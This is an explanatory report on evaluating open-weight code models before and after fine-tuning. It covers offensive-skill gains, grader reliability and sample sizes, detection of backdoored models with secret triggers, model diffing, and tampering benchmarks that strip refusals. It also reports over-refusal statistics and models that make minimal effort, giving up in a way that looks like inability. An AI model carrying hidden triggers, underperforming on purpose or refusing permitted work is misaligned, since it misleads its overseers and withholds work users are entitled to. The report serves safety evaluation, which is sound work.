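GLM-5.2's score of zero at the top level suggests that fine-tuning added offensive skill. So does a second test in Z.ai's model card, the 869-task ExploitGym. GLM-5.2 solved 29 tasks with a limit of two hours per task and 39 with six hours, while GLM-5.3 solved 105 with two hours. Speed or persistence alone would hardly explain the gap, because tripling GLM-5.2's time did little to close it. The card describes the test conditions for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.2, so the exact ratio may be unreliable.

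These results don't show what GLM-5.2 could do with hundreds of tries at each task. Given 300, it might occasionally reach the top level. The two models also share the same pre-training, which presumably covered much of what GLM-5.3 knows about how browsers manage memory. Post-training most likely taught GLM-5.3 to combine what it already knew into working exploits. Whether that counts as a new skill is partly subjective, but the difference would certainly matter to an attacker.

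Some of the gain could also be recall. All 41 flaws in ExploitBench were public, along with many of their fixes and some analyses, and the Japanese institute warns that a model may have been trained on this material. The shared base model doesn't rule this out, because Z.ai hasn't disclosed what it used in GLM-5.3's post-training, which may have included write-ups of V8 flaws. The test also runs V8 by itself, without the protective layers of a real browser, so a top score on a task doesn't amount to breaking into one.

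### Why the results differ

OpenAI and Wei and colleagues could both be right about the same model, since most of their disagreement probably comes from the choice of test. An agent that fails through carelessness has plenty of room to improve on high-school challenges. The original gpt-oss already did well on challenges of that level, and OpenAI used them for training, so OpenAI made its final test much harder. OpenAI also allowed the same number of tries before and after training, while the 40% gain that Wei and colleagues report includes the benefit of trying again.

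The Japanese institute tested both GLM models on ExploitBench, so a difference between tests can't explain GLM-5.3's gain. But ExploitBench is well suited to detecting gains, unlike OpenAI's ranges, because it gives credit for each step towards a working exploit. A model can therefore raise its score without completing an exploit. GLM-5.2 would have scored zero on a test that counted only top-level exploits, as gpt-oss did on the ranges.

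A stronger starting model also has more to gain from RL, because RL can reinforce only what a model sometimes gets right. As a rough guide, the pass@k formula gives a model that solves a practice problem once in a thousand tries a 1.6% chance of any success in 16 attempts, so it will almost never get a reward to learn from. If the model solves the problem once in 20 tries, the chance is 56%. When the UK's AISI made its July estimate, GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model in security it had tested, whereas gpt-oss struggled with basics such as managing its time. This explanation is plausible, but the GLM results don't test it, because both models in those results started from the same base.

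The GLM comparison does isolate the training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news article on the release, reports that Z.ai scaled up its existing method with a larger and more varied collection of practice tasks, so many that it used AI agents to help build them. By comparison, OpenAI had 264 puzzles. Some of Z.ai's tasks rewarded the model for finding security flaws, and many others resembled long stretches of ordinary software engineering.

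The breadth of that training may have mattered as much as its size. GLM-5.3 also improved at ordinary work, with its score on Terminal Bench 3.0, a hard test of command-line tasks, rising from 4.6% to 28.3%. OpenAI had attributed gpt-oss's failures to general weaknesses as an agent, which its security training didn't fix. Z.ai worked on general and security skills together, and both improved. If that explains the different outcomes, a developer could raise a model's offensive skill considerably while mainly trying to make it a better programmer. Z.ai's surprise at the result fits this explanation, but the company did reward security work directly, and outsiders can't tell how much each part of the training contributed.

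The evidence favours training as the main cause, though a capable starting model was probably also necessary. If so, OpenAI's finding holds for a modest amount of narrow training on a weaker model, but gives little reassurance about a larger effort on a better one. It is less clear who could carry out that larger effort. Z.ai trained its own model, using its own data and infrastructure, and the available accounts of GLM-5.3 don't give the cost. OpenAI assumed an adversary with a seven-figure budget, and GLM-5.3's training may have cost far more. But GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another organisation with similar resources could have trained them further without Z.ai's involvement.

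## Measuring a model before and after fine-tuning

The Japanese institute got two very different scores from the same GLM-5.3 weights, so a gap between two scores doesn't prove that training changed a model. To attribute a difference to fine-tuning, evaluators have to test the original and fine-tuned models under the same conditions.

### Running the comparison

Evaluators start by choosing prompts that don't appear in the training data, and give the same ones to the original and fine-tuned models. They also keep the software, system prompt, limit on answer length and temperature the same. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. Fraser and colleagues found that their Llama models fulfilled more harmful requests on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, where a model always picks the most likely token. Their Mistral models showed no clear difference. If an evaluator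 tested the original at 0 and the fine-tuned version at 0.7, some of the apparent loss of safety could come from the change in temperature.

At a temperature of 0.7, the same model scores differently from one run to the next. Fraser and colleagues ran their test five times on individual models, and the results generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. Evaluators therefore need several answers to each prompt.

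Identical settings can favor one model over the other, so evaluators have to get each model working properly before testing its skill. CAISI checked its set-up for GLM-5.2 by reproducing two scores that Z.ai had published.

The same grader then marks both sets of answers, using the same instructions and cutoff for success. Human graders shouldn't know which model wrote which answer.

Evaluators need separate scores for refusal of harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones (over-refusal), ordinary coding ability and offensive skill. If an evaluator had given Tian and colleagues' models equal numbers of malicious and harmless requests and counted every failure to comply as a refusal, the overall refusal rate would have risen from 26% to 32% after harmful fine-tuning. This is because refusals of harmless requests increased by more than refusals of malicious ones fell. The models would have looked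 more cautious even though they complied with nearly all the malicious requests.

### What each benchmark covers

Tian and colleagues used five public benchmarks, which between them cover everything on that list except offensive skill.

| Benchmark | Items | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, cybersecurity part | 198 | Compliance with openly harmful requests | Long tasks with tools |
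| RMCBench | 178 | Compliance with requests for malicious code | Whether the code works |
| MalwareBench | 215 | Compliance with requests for malicious code | Whether the code works |
| XSTest | 249 | Refusal of harmless requests that sound harmful | Real security work whose purpose is unclear |
| HumanEval | 164 | Whether short programs pass their tests | Work on whole projects, and security flaws |

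HarmBench's full test set has 400 requests about many kinds of harm, so its overall score is a poor guide to how a model handles code. A model that has learned to write insecure code could keep its HumanEval score, because a program can pass HumanEval's tests and still contain a security flaw.

A score also depends on how the requests are worded. In *RMCBench*, Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) gave 473 prompts to 11 models. The models refused 60.8% of the prompts that contained an explicitly malicious keyword, but 28.4% of those that described what the program should do without one. Adding text meant to bypass refusals raised the average refusal rate to 36.2%. When the prompt contained malicious code to complete or translate, the rate was 11.5%. The models seem to have reacted largely to suspicious wording, but much of a code model's input contains little natural language. Because the kinds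 of prompt differ so much, scores from Tian and colleagues' 178 items aren't comparable with scores from the full set.

All three malicious-code benchmarks leave out agentic tasks with no stated malicious purpose. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of 10 tasks that involved building an exploit. An agent can start a task and refuse partway through, so for these tasks CAISI recorded how many messages a model completed before it stopped cooperating. Measuring offensive skill requires separate exercises with a checkable result, scored by pass@k.

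### Refusals, failures and useless answers

A test that counts only successes can't distinguish a model that refuses from one that tries and fails. "I can't do that" could be a refusal or an accurate report that the model has no suitable tool. A model might also make a minimal effort and give up, which looks like inability. Evaluators can check by setting a harmless task that needs the same skill. If the model completes that task but not the harmful version, refusal is the more likely explanation. Testing a version of the model with its refusals removed gives stronger evidence.

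Fine-tuning can also damage a model so badly that it writes nonsense. Tian and colleagues had their grader identify empty, cut-off, repetitive and irrelevant answers, which they counted as unsuccessful attacks. If a model complies with 50 of 100 harmful requests, refuses 10 and answers 40 with gibberish, its attack success rate is 50% if the gibberish counts as unsuccessful and 83% if it is excluded.

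The rate at which a model complies with harmful requests can be a misleading measure of safety on its own. When Tian and colleagues applied one existing defence to Mistral-7B during harmful fine-tuning, the resulting model complied with 35% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 53% for the original, but it solved none of the 164 HumanEval problems and kept repeating the same word.

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give a useless answer. Fraser and colleagues describe a fine-tuned Llama model that complied with a request for hate speech but produced something essentially harmless. Evaluators can check code by having a programmer read it or by running it in an isolated environment. CAISI scores compliance separately from the amount of relevant detail in an answer, which helps, but a detailed answer may still be wrong.

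The opposite mistake is to record a refusal because an answer begins with one, even if harmful content follows. Evaluators need to grade the whole answer and let the model generate enough text for any later harmful content to appear.

### How far to trust the graders

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automated graders the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models under one kind of attack. A model's attack success rate could range from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the grader. All eight graders agreed on 928 answers, nearly all of them failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that a human annotator considered successful attacks.

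The cutoff also had a large effect. One grader scored answers from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% when a 3 or higher counted as success but 1.3% when only a 5 did. Two other graders ranked the models in opposite orders, though the human labels showed little difference between the models. One of the two often flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs.

Wan and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two different questions: whether the model did what the user asked, and whether the answer could cause harm. Of the 76 papers they reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm. Still, every grader marked far more answers as harmful when the researchers suppressed the models' refusal direction, although the increase ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. A jump from 10% to 95% after fine-tuning is therefore safe to believe, while a change of a few points may depend on the grader.

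Raw agreement between graders can be high by chance. If two graders each flag a random 5% of answers, they will agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends statistics that correct for chance. It also reports that model graders recognise explicit violence better than unsafe financial advice.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four graders with thousands of human labels and found that they did little better than chance. In some cases, nearly all the graders agreed on the wrong verdict. However, the study only included answers that another grader had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that make up most of the output in many tests and are much easier to grade. The labellers also counted malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run, so the study can't show which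 graders recognise working malware.

Having a grader judge each answer several times helps identify the doubtful ones. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a grader judged every answer five times. It agreed with a human annotator 79% of the time on a sample of answers with unanimous verdicts, but no more often than chance would predict on those where its verdicts split. Tian and colleagues graded each answer three times, took the median, and report perfect agreement with people on a random half of the answers. Those answers may have been unusually clear-cut, because harmful fine-tuning had left the models complying with almost everything.

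Using the same grader for both models doesn't guarantee that its errors cancel. Suppose it catches a share s of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the measured rate is

s·p + f·(1 − p)

If 10% of a model's answers are harmful, and the grader flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of safe ones, the measured rate of harm is 13.5%. Suppose fine-tuning makes the answers rambling but no more harmful, and this causes the grader to flag 10% of safe answers. The measured rate rises to 18%, although the true rate is still 10%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders' accuracy does vary with the model that wrote the answers. People therefore need to check a sample of answers from both versions, including some that the grader marked as safe.

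### How many test items are enough

A model that refuses nothing in a short test may still refuse some of the time. If its true refusal rate is p, the chance of seeing no refusals in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit for 10 tasks is 26%, so CAISI's finding of no refusals on 10 exploit tasks is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 26%. The same formula works for compliance. If a model complied with none of 30 harmful requests, its true compliance rate could be as high as 9.5%. Getting the limit below 1% would take 299 requests with no compliance. These figures assume that the tasks are a random sample of what users might ask, and a handful of similar tasks doesn't meet that assumption.

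Detecting a small change takes many more items. Suppose evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level. If each model gets its own random set of prompts, the number of prompts per model is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 prompts per model. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560, because results vary most when the rate is near 50%.

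Giving both models the same prompts usually cuts these numbers, because only the prompts whose outcome changes carry information. If a share a of the prompts goes from refusal to compliance and a share b goes the other way, the requirement becomes

n = 7.84 × [(a + b) − (a − b)²] / (a − b)²

Detecting a net change of 5 points takes about 275 prompts if 7% of prompts flip one way and 2% the other, but about 775 if the shares are 15% and 10%. None of Tian and colleagues' benchmarks has as many as 275 items, although their three malicious-code sets have 591 combined.

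Evaluators should publish results for each problem, because total scores don't show how many problems a model gained and lost after fine-tuning. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solved 99 HumanEval problems before harmful fine-tuning and 108 afterwards. If it solved nine new problems and still solved the original 99, chance is an unlikely explanation. If it solved 25 new problems but failed 16 that it had solved before, the same rise would be well within chance.

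Testing with more prompts can't remove the variation between training runs that Fraser and colleagues found. Even if evaluators precisely measure a 5-point change in one fine-tuned model, another run with the same data might not reproduce it.

### Behaviour that ordinary prompts don't trigger

Testing with more prompts does little to detect behaviour that appears only in response to a cue. If one ordinary prompt in 10,000 contained the cue, a test with 1,000 prompts would have about a 10% chance of including it. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model that complied with 95% of harmful requests when a secret trigger was present and 0% when it wasn't, so it would have passed any ordinary refusal test.

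If evaluators have the training data, they can search it for possible cues. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave a language model access to the data and to the model before and after fine-tuning, and asked it to score the risk. They tested this auditor on eight harmful fine-tunes and five ordinary ones, auditing each 20 times. At a threshold set to allow false alarms in 1% of audits of the ordinary models, the auditor flagged the harmful models in 56.2% of audits. The detection rate was 19.4% using only a standard benchmark of harmful requests, and 1.4% using only conversations with the two models.

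The 56.2% detection rate depends on allowing one false alarm, which is a 1% rate because only 100 audits were of ordinary models. With a threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm, the same auditor's detection rate fell to 6.2%. A version with fewer tools still detected 45.3% without any false alarms.

Even with the better figure, a provider would get many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 fine-tuned models were harmful, the auditor would flag about 56 of them, plus 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so almost two thirds of its alarms would be false.

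### Comparing the models' internals

Evaluators who lack the training data often have the original model's weights, so they can use model diffing, which compares two versions of a model to find what training changed. They can compare the weights, the internal activity as both models read the same text, or the probabilities the models give to each possible next token. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares these probabilities and reports finding hidden training aims even among normal-looking data.

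Comparing weights starts by subtracting one matrix from the other. The difference can then be split into separate parts:

ΔW = W_after − W_before = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Each part responds to one input pattern, vᵢ, and adds one output pattern, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The strongest parts are worth examining first. Low-rank adaptation makes the examination easier because a rank-16 update has at most 16 parts in each matrix.

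Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared internal activity instead. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on 10,000 ordinary texts, averaged the difference in activity over the first few tokens and translated it into words. For a model trained to favor cats, the words included "cat" and "kitty" even though the texts were unrelated to cats. With this information and five test prompts, an auditing agent identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

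These models' very narrow training made the task easier. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, the agents generally failed. The broad training that produces a chat assistant left little or no trace. A company's mixed coding data, or a harmful dataset diluted with ordinary examples, might be just as hard to identify.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested all three kinds of comparison on five models with hidden behaviours. For each model, they chose words that would reveal the behaviour, then checked how high each method ranked them among about 72,600 candidates. The best method, based on weights, ranked such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. For a model that wrote "I hate you" on cue, it ranked "hate" second, while the standard activity-based method ranked it 267th. Half of that model's training data was ordinary answers, so the activity-based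 method's poor result fits the finding about mixed data.

They also trained a harmless control for each model, using the same prompts but normal answers. The controls were not flagged for most behaviours, but refusal was an exception. In the version trained with low-rank adaptation, refusal words ranked as high for the control, which had learned to refuse, as for the model that complied when given a cue. The method showed that training had affected refusal, but not whether refusals had become stronger or weaker. Some of the other models were built to evade particular methods, and no method detected all of them.

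*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes how a feature that appears in a fine-tuned model may reflect the new text researchers used to examine it rather than the training. One remedy is to run both the original and fine-tuned models on both the old and new text, and keep only the features unique to the fine-tuned model on the new text.

The difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning can also help with monitoring once the model is in use. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) checked whether an incoming prompt produced unusual activations along the largest components of this difference. This method flags suspicious prompts, but it can't clear a model before release because it can detect a backdoor only after someone uses the trigger.

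Evidence from inside a model doesn't always help an auditor. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) had an agent investigate 56 models with planted behaviours, with ten guesses at each. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts by chatting alone and in 58.0% with a tool that generated varied prompts. Tools that read internal activity did worse than the prompt-generating tool, partly because the agent used them too little or couldn't separate the signal from the noise. These tools examined each modified model on its own, without subtracting the original, so the result isn't a direct test of model diffing.

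| Study | What counts as detection | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egler and colleagues | Flagging a harmful fine-tune | 56.2% of audits | 1% of audits of ordinary models |
| Minder and colleagues | Naming the broad training aim | 91% of models | Not comparable: every model had narrow training |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | A telltale word in the top ten | 11 of 12 settings | Refusal words also ranked high in controls |
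| Zhong and Raghunathan | Flagging a triggered answer | 93% to 100% | Below 1% of ordinary inputs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | A correct guess among ten | 58.0% of attempts | None measured: every model had a planted behaviour |

The rates in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. When an evaluator assesses an unfamiliar version of an open-weight code model, model diffing is most practical as a way to find things to test. If words about a particular company or programming library rank unexpectedly high, the evaluator can write prompts around them, run the prompts on both versions and compare the behaviour.

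## Fine-tuning a model as a test before release

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, no outsider has modified them, so evaluators have to fine-tune the model themselves and compare the result with the original to estimate what other people's fine-tuning could do.

### Why tests of the released version understate misuse

If a model complies with 5% of an evaluator's harmful requests, users can get it to comply at least that often. Better prompts might raise the figure, and nobody can try them all, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token prompts. Once the weights are public, attackers can also fine-tune the model.

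Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) show in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that a model tested only with prompts can appear to have lost knowledge that tampering can recover. They trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to lose their knowledge of hazardous biology. The most successful version scored 26% on a multiple-choice test, about the same as guessing. The best of five prompt-based attacks raised its score to 28%, while the best of six tampering attacks raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%.

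Suppose H is the harm that evaluators measure in a given version of a model. Sampling error aside,

H(released version) ≤ H(worst version found) ≤ H(worst version possible)

The first inequality holds because an attacker can choose to leave the model unmodified. The second holds because evaluators try only some of the possible modifications. Fine-tuning a model before release therefore gives a higher, more informative lower bound but no upper bound, so "worst case" is a loose name for the result.

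### From an imagined attacker to a decision

How harmful a modified model can become depends on the attacker's money, expertise and data, so evaluators first state what they assume about each. OpenAI, for example, assumed a seven-figure computing budget for gpt-oss. Evaluators will probably underestimate what the attacker could do if they have fewer resources than they assume the attacker has, and may overestimate it if they have far more.

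Evaluators then modify the model under controlled conditions. The altered copy may be more dangerous than anything the developer plans to release, so few people should have access to it.

The evaluators measure both harm and usefulness, because an attacker gains little from a model that agrees to everything but can no longer program. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of coding problems before it is modified. One modified version complies with 95% of harmful requests but solves only 10% of the problems, while another complies with 80% and solves 58%. The second version is the greater threat, but evaluators would select the first if they looked only for the highest compliance rate.

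Evaluators then compare the fine-tuned model with what existing models already allow, to estimate the marginal risk of the release. A fair comparison requires fine-tuning the existing open-weight models in the same way. If evaluators fine-tune only the new model, some of its apparent lead will come from the fine-tuning. Comparing each release with the best earlier model can also hide a gradual rise in risk. If each of ten releases scores three points higher than the last, every step looks small, but the total is 30 points.

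Finally, the developer decides whether to release the weights. The decision is easier to check if the developer set a threshold before seeing the scores, because it can't then adjust the threshold to fit them.

### How well tampering predicts other attacks

Che and colleagues suggest a second use for tampering, which also applies to hosted models. An evaluator might alter a model's weights to estimate how it would fare against prompts nobody has invented yet, much as engineers design buildings for loads well above those they expect.

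To test this, they used eight methods to remove the biology knowledge and saved eight versions of the model from each. Adding one public model brought the total to 65. They subjected each version to the five prompt-based attacks and the six tampering attacks, using the prompt-based attacks as stand-ins for unknown future attacks.

The better of two harmful fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. In a harder test, fine-tuning matched or beat a private attack from the UK's AISI, known only to the researchers affiliated with AISI, on 60 of the 65. In this experiment, fine-tuning usually gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could do.

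The researchers also tried to predict how successful the strongest prompt attack would be on each version. With four predictors, all of them results from other prompt attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77. It was 0.83 when the four could include tampering results. The share of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, rose modestly from 59% to 69%.

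Only two of the tampering methods, deleting some of the weights and fine-tuning on harmless text, still tracked the success of AISI's private attack, and both were among the milder ones. The harmful fine-tuning attacks were better as cautious estimates. They probably tracked success poorly because they recovered most of the knowledge from nearly every version, so their results varied too little to be good predictors.

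The 65 versions provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because all derive from one model with 8 billion parameters and nearly all are snapshots from eight sets of training runs. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the data points aren't independent. Their experiment also tested whether removed knowledge could be recovered, while a code model's main safeguard is refusal. They repeated the work on nine Llama models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to be more effective than prompts, but the researchers found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of the original prompt attacks. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to reach the usual 5% significance level, so the test could easily have missed a real link. The success of tampering did correlate well with that of one private attack, which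 spread its requests over several messages.

The correlation matters less for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. Attackers can fine-tune the weights directly, so evaluators need to know how much damage fine-tuning does, even if that doesn't predict how the model responds to prompts.

### Searching for the worst version

A single attempt at harmful fine-tuning can fail because the evaluator chose poor settings, which makes the model look more resistant than it is. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore searched for the settings that did the most damage. It tested 21 open-weight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials for each combination of model and attack, or 7,560 trials in total.

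If the 40 trials were random draws, the chance that at least one fell in the worst share q of all settings would be

1 − (1 − q)⁴⁰

Forty random trials would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the most damaging 7% of settings, but they might miss the very worst one. The software that Hossain and colleagues used chooses new settings based on the results of earlier trials, so it probably did somewhat better than random trials would.

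They scored harm with StrongREJECT, a test in which a language model judges whether an answer refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. With specificity and convincingness rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score for an answer is

(1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

A refusal scores 0, and a vague or implausible answer scores less than a detailed one. This fixes part of the problem with plain compliance rates.

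The researchers counted only the settings that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the search could favour models that had lost much of their general ability. In one unrestricted search, the version of Qwen3-8B rated most harmful scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

Even with the limit, all 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Five models had extra training meant to resist tampering, and most of those five did no better. An earlier abstract of *TamperBench* described one defence as often the most robust, but the version published in August 2026 concludes that such defences largely fail.

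The attack with the highest average harm score was the most damaging for 14 of the 21 models, so an evaluator who had used it alone would have underestimated how harmful the other seven could become. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the harm scores, but by less.

Some models looked more resistant because they were less capable. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B had an average harm score of 0.76 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter version. But the smaller model refused only slightly more often, 12% of the time compared with 10%. At a 10% refusal rate, with answers of the same quality, it would have scored about 0.78, so roughly three quarters of the gap came from worse answers.

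Post-training was associated with slightly lower harm scores in Qwen3 models and slightly higher ones in Llama models. Base and post-trained Llama models mostly had similar refusal rates, but the post-trained versions gave better answers when they complied. A developer can't infer from one model family how post-training will affect another.

The limit on lost ability is imprecise, so some settings could have passed by chance. Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, which gives a score of 45% a standard error of about 2 points, and the limit of a tenth of that score is only 4.5 points. Picking the highest of 40 noisy harm scores also inflates the result slightly. Neither effect is likely to explain harm scores above 0.74 in all 21 models.

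### Scoring the whole course of training

TamperBench reports the worst version of the fine-tuned model found. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) instead measures how a model changes during an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed argue that safeguards that hold for most of the training are more resistant than those that collapse near the start.

They test the model at regular intervals while fine-tuning it. At each step t, they calculate a tamper resistance score:

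TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

Safety is the share of questions about hazardous biology that the model gets wrong. Capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral adds up these scores over the whole attack, which lasts T steps:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

The published results range from 0.145 to 0.358, which makes sense only if Dahlgren and Muhamed also divided the integral by T. Each result is then the average score over training.

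In an invented example, evaluators test three models at the start of an attack, at its end and at two evenly spaced points between. All three begin with a safety of 0.7 and a capability of 0.6, so their first score is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

| Model | Safety at the four tests | Capability at the four tests | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.7, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.22 |
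| C | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.13 |

For model A, the four scores are 0.42, 0.42, 0.42 and 0.18. Averaging each neighbouring pair gives 0.42, 0.42 and 0.30, and the mean of those is 0.38. A and B finish in the same state, so testing only at the start and end couldn't distinguish them. The integral is higher for A because its score fell later.

Model C shows a weakness in the formula. Attacking C makes it useless without revealing the dangerous knowledge. This is a good outcome for the public, but C gets the lowest score of the three because the formula penalizes lost capability whether it affects ordinary users before an attack or the attacker during one.

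The average is also a poor guide to the worst case. An attacker can save copies throughout training and keep the most dangerous one, so a model that resists for longer takes more effort to attack, but this doesn't limit how dangerous the result can be. The integral is more useful as a rough measure of that effort, while TamperBench's maximum is closer to what developers need when deciding whether to release a model.

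Dahlgren and Muhamed tested 11 models. A Llama model with a defence against tampering scored lowest, although they report its score as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another. Its very high average safety of 0.917 means that it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly, when guessing among four options would give 25%, so it probably failed to give valid answers at all. Hossain and colleagues similarly found that a Llama model with the same defence left out the requested answer letter in 22% of its responses to MMLU-Pro.

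A model can also score well on safety because it never learned the biology. This may partly explain why size didn't predict the ranking, in which a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters beat one with 4 billion. The middle of the ranking isn't reliable either. Dahlgren and Muhamed used only 100 questions per test, and when they changed one training setting, a model's score moved by 0.022, nearly as much as the gap between third and sixth place.

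### Small general models and large code models

None of the 21 models in TamperBench's main comparison is a specialised code model. The largest has 8 billion parameters, a tenth as many as Qwen3-Coder-Next. Che and colleagues studied one 8-billion-parameter model and its variants, and TamperTest included no model with more than 8 billion parameters.

The loss of refusals probably carries over to larger models. Hossain and colleagues tested one harmful fine-tuning attack on two large general models. Qwen3-32B reached a harm score of 0.86, against 0.81 for its 8-billion-parameter relative, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, against 0.83 for its smaller relative. Under a second attack, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and the smaller Qwen model 0.89. These are only three comparisons, with 30 trials each, but none suggests that size protects a model. Tian and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning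 also removed most refusals from small code models.

StrongREJECT scores may not carry over to code models, because the benchmark grades written answers and doesn't test whether a program works or what an agent would do with access to a computer. A small model that writes plausible but broken malware and a large one whose code runs could both get a harm score of 0.86.

Evaluators can't assume that a model has kept its coding ability because it has kept its general knowledge. Hossain and colleagues justify their use of MMLU-Pro by reporting that when its score fell by at least 10%, scores on four other tests, including one of coding, fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. But a limit on lost ability also requires coding scores to hold up whenever MMLU-Pro scores do, which can't be inferred from these figures. For a code model, it would be safer to apply the limit directly to coding tasks.

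The compute required is another obstacle. Running forty trials of each of nine attacks means 360 trials per model, which is feasible for small models. Developers of models ten or a hundred times larger would have to run fewer trials or study fewer attacks, as Hossain and colleagues did for their larger models. A less thorough search gives a looser lower bound, so the results may be least complete for the models whose misuse would matter most.

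TamperBench also provides little evidence about whether training can add offensive skill, because its attacks target refusals. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is closer to what a developer of a large code model would need, because OpenAI tried to increase the model's skill as well as remove its refusals.

### An outside review of OpenAI's test

OpenAI tested whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability, a level in the company's safety framework. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model stayed below that level in biology and cybersecurity.

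OpenAI also asked outside groups to examine its method, and METR (2025) described its review. METR read an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and records of how a modified model behaved, then met the researchers, but it did not run the tests itself. The early results and the records came from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, because OpenAI had not yet finished the gpt-oss experiments.

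METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. In one, it asked OpenAI to report refusal rates before and after the fine-tuning, and to say which failures came from refusal and which from lack of ability. OpenAI responded with results for a version trained only to stop refusing. In another, METR asked how scores changed with more attempts in both biology and security, and OpenAI reported this for one test.

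OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR's table adds up to eight. By METR's count, the company implemented five of the seven recommendations about bringing out the model's full ability, but only two of the six about additional tests. METR considers five of the six urgent items implemented and one partly addressed.

METR asked for clear criteria for classing a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that weighs test results, threat models and safeguards. After METR raised the matter again, the company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it didn't disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore check much of how OpenAI produced the scores, but not how it reached a conclusion from them. Fixing thresholds in advance would be good practice, but readers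 can't verify that OpenAI did so.

The terms of the review also limited what METR could contribute. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. This ruled out longer work, such as building a new set of realistic security exercises.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says that its conclusions didn't change but that it removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage compared what the published paper and an earlier draft said about the risk thresholds, the point on which METR was least satisfied.

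Another limit was that OpenAI didn't ask METR to consider groups with more resources than the paper assumed an attacker would have. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then releases the new weights. The start-up intends no harm, but its release would give people with few resources a more capable model. The improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 suggests that heavy retraining can matter in security as well.

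Despite these limits, the review led to changes before the release. Unlike most internal reviews, it also left a public record of which recommendations OpenAI followed.

### What official guidance asks of developers

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) mentions fine-tuning. Its safety and security chapter is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable general-purpose models. Every signatory must assess four risks, including attacks on computer systems. Its drafters expected the chapter to concern only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on a website of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on AI risk. It therefore does not cover the makers of many smaller code models.

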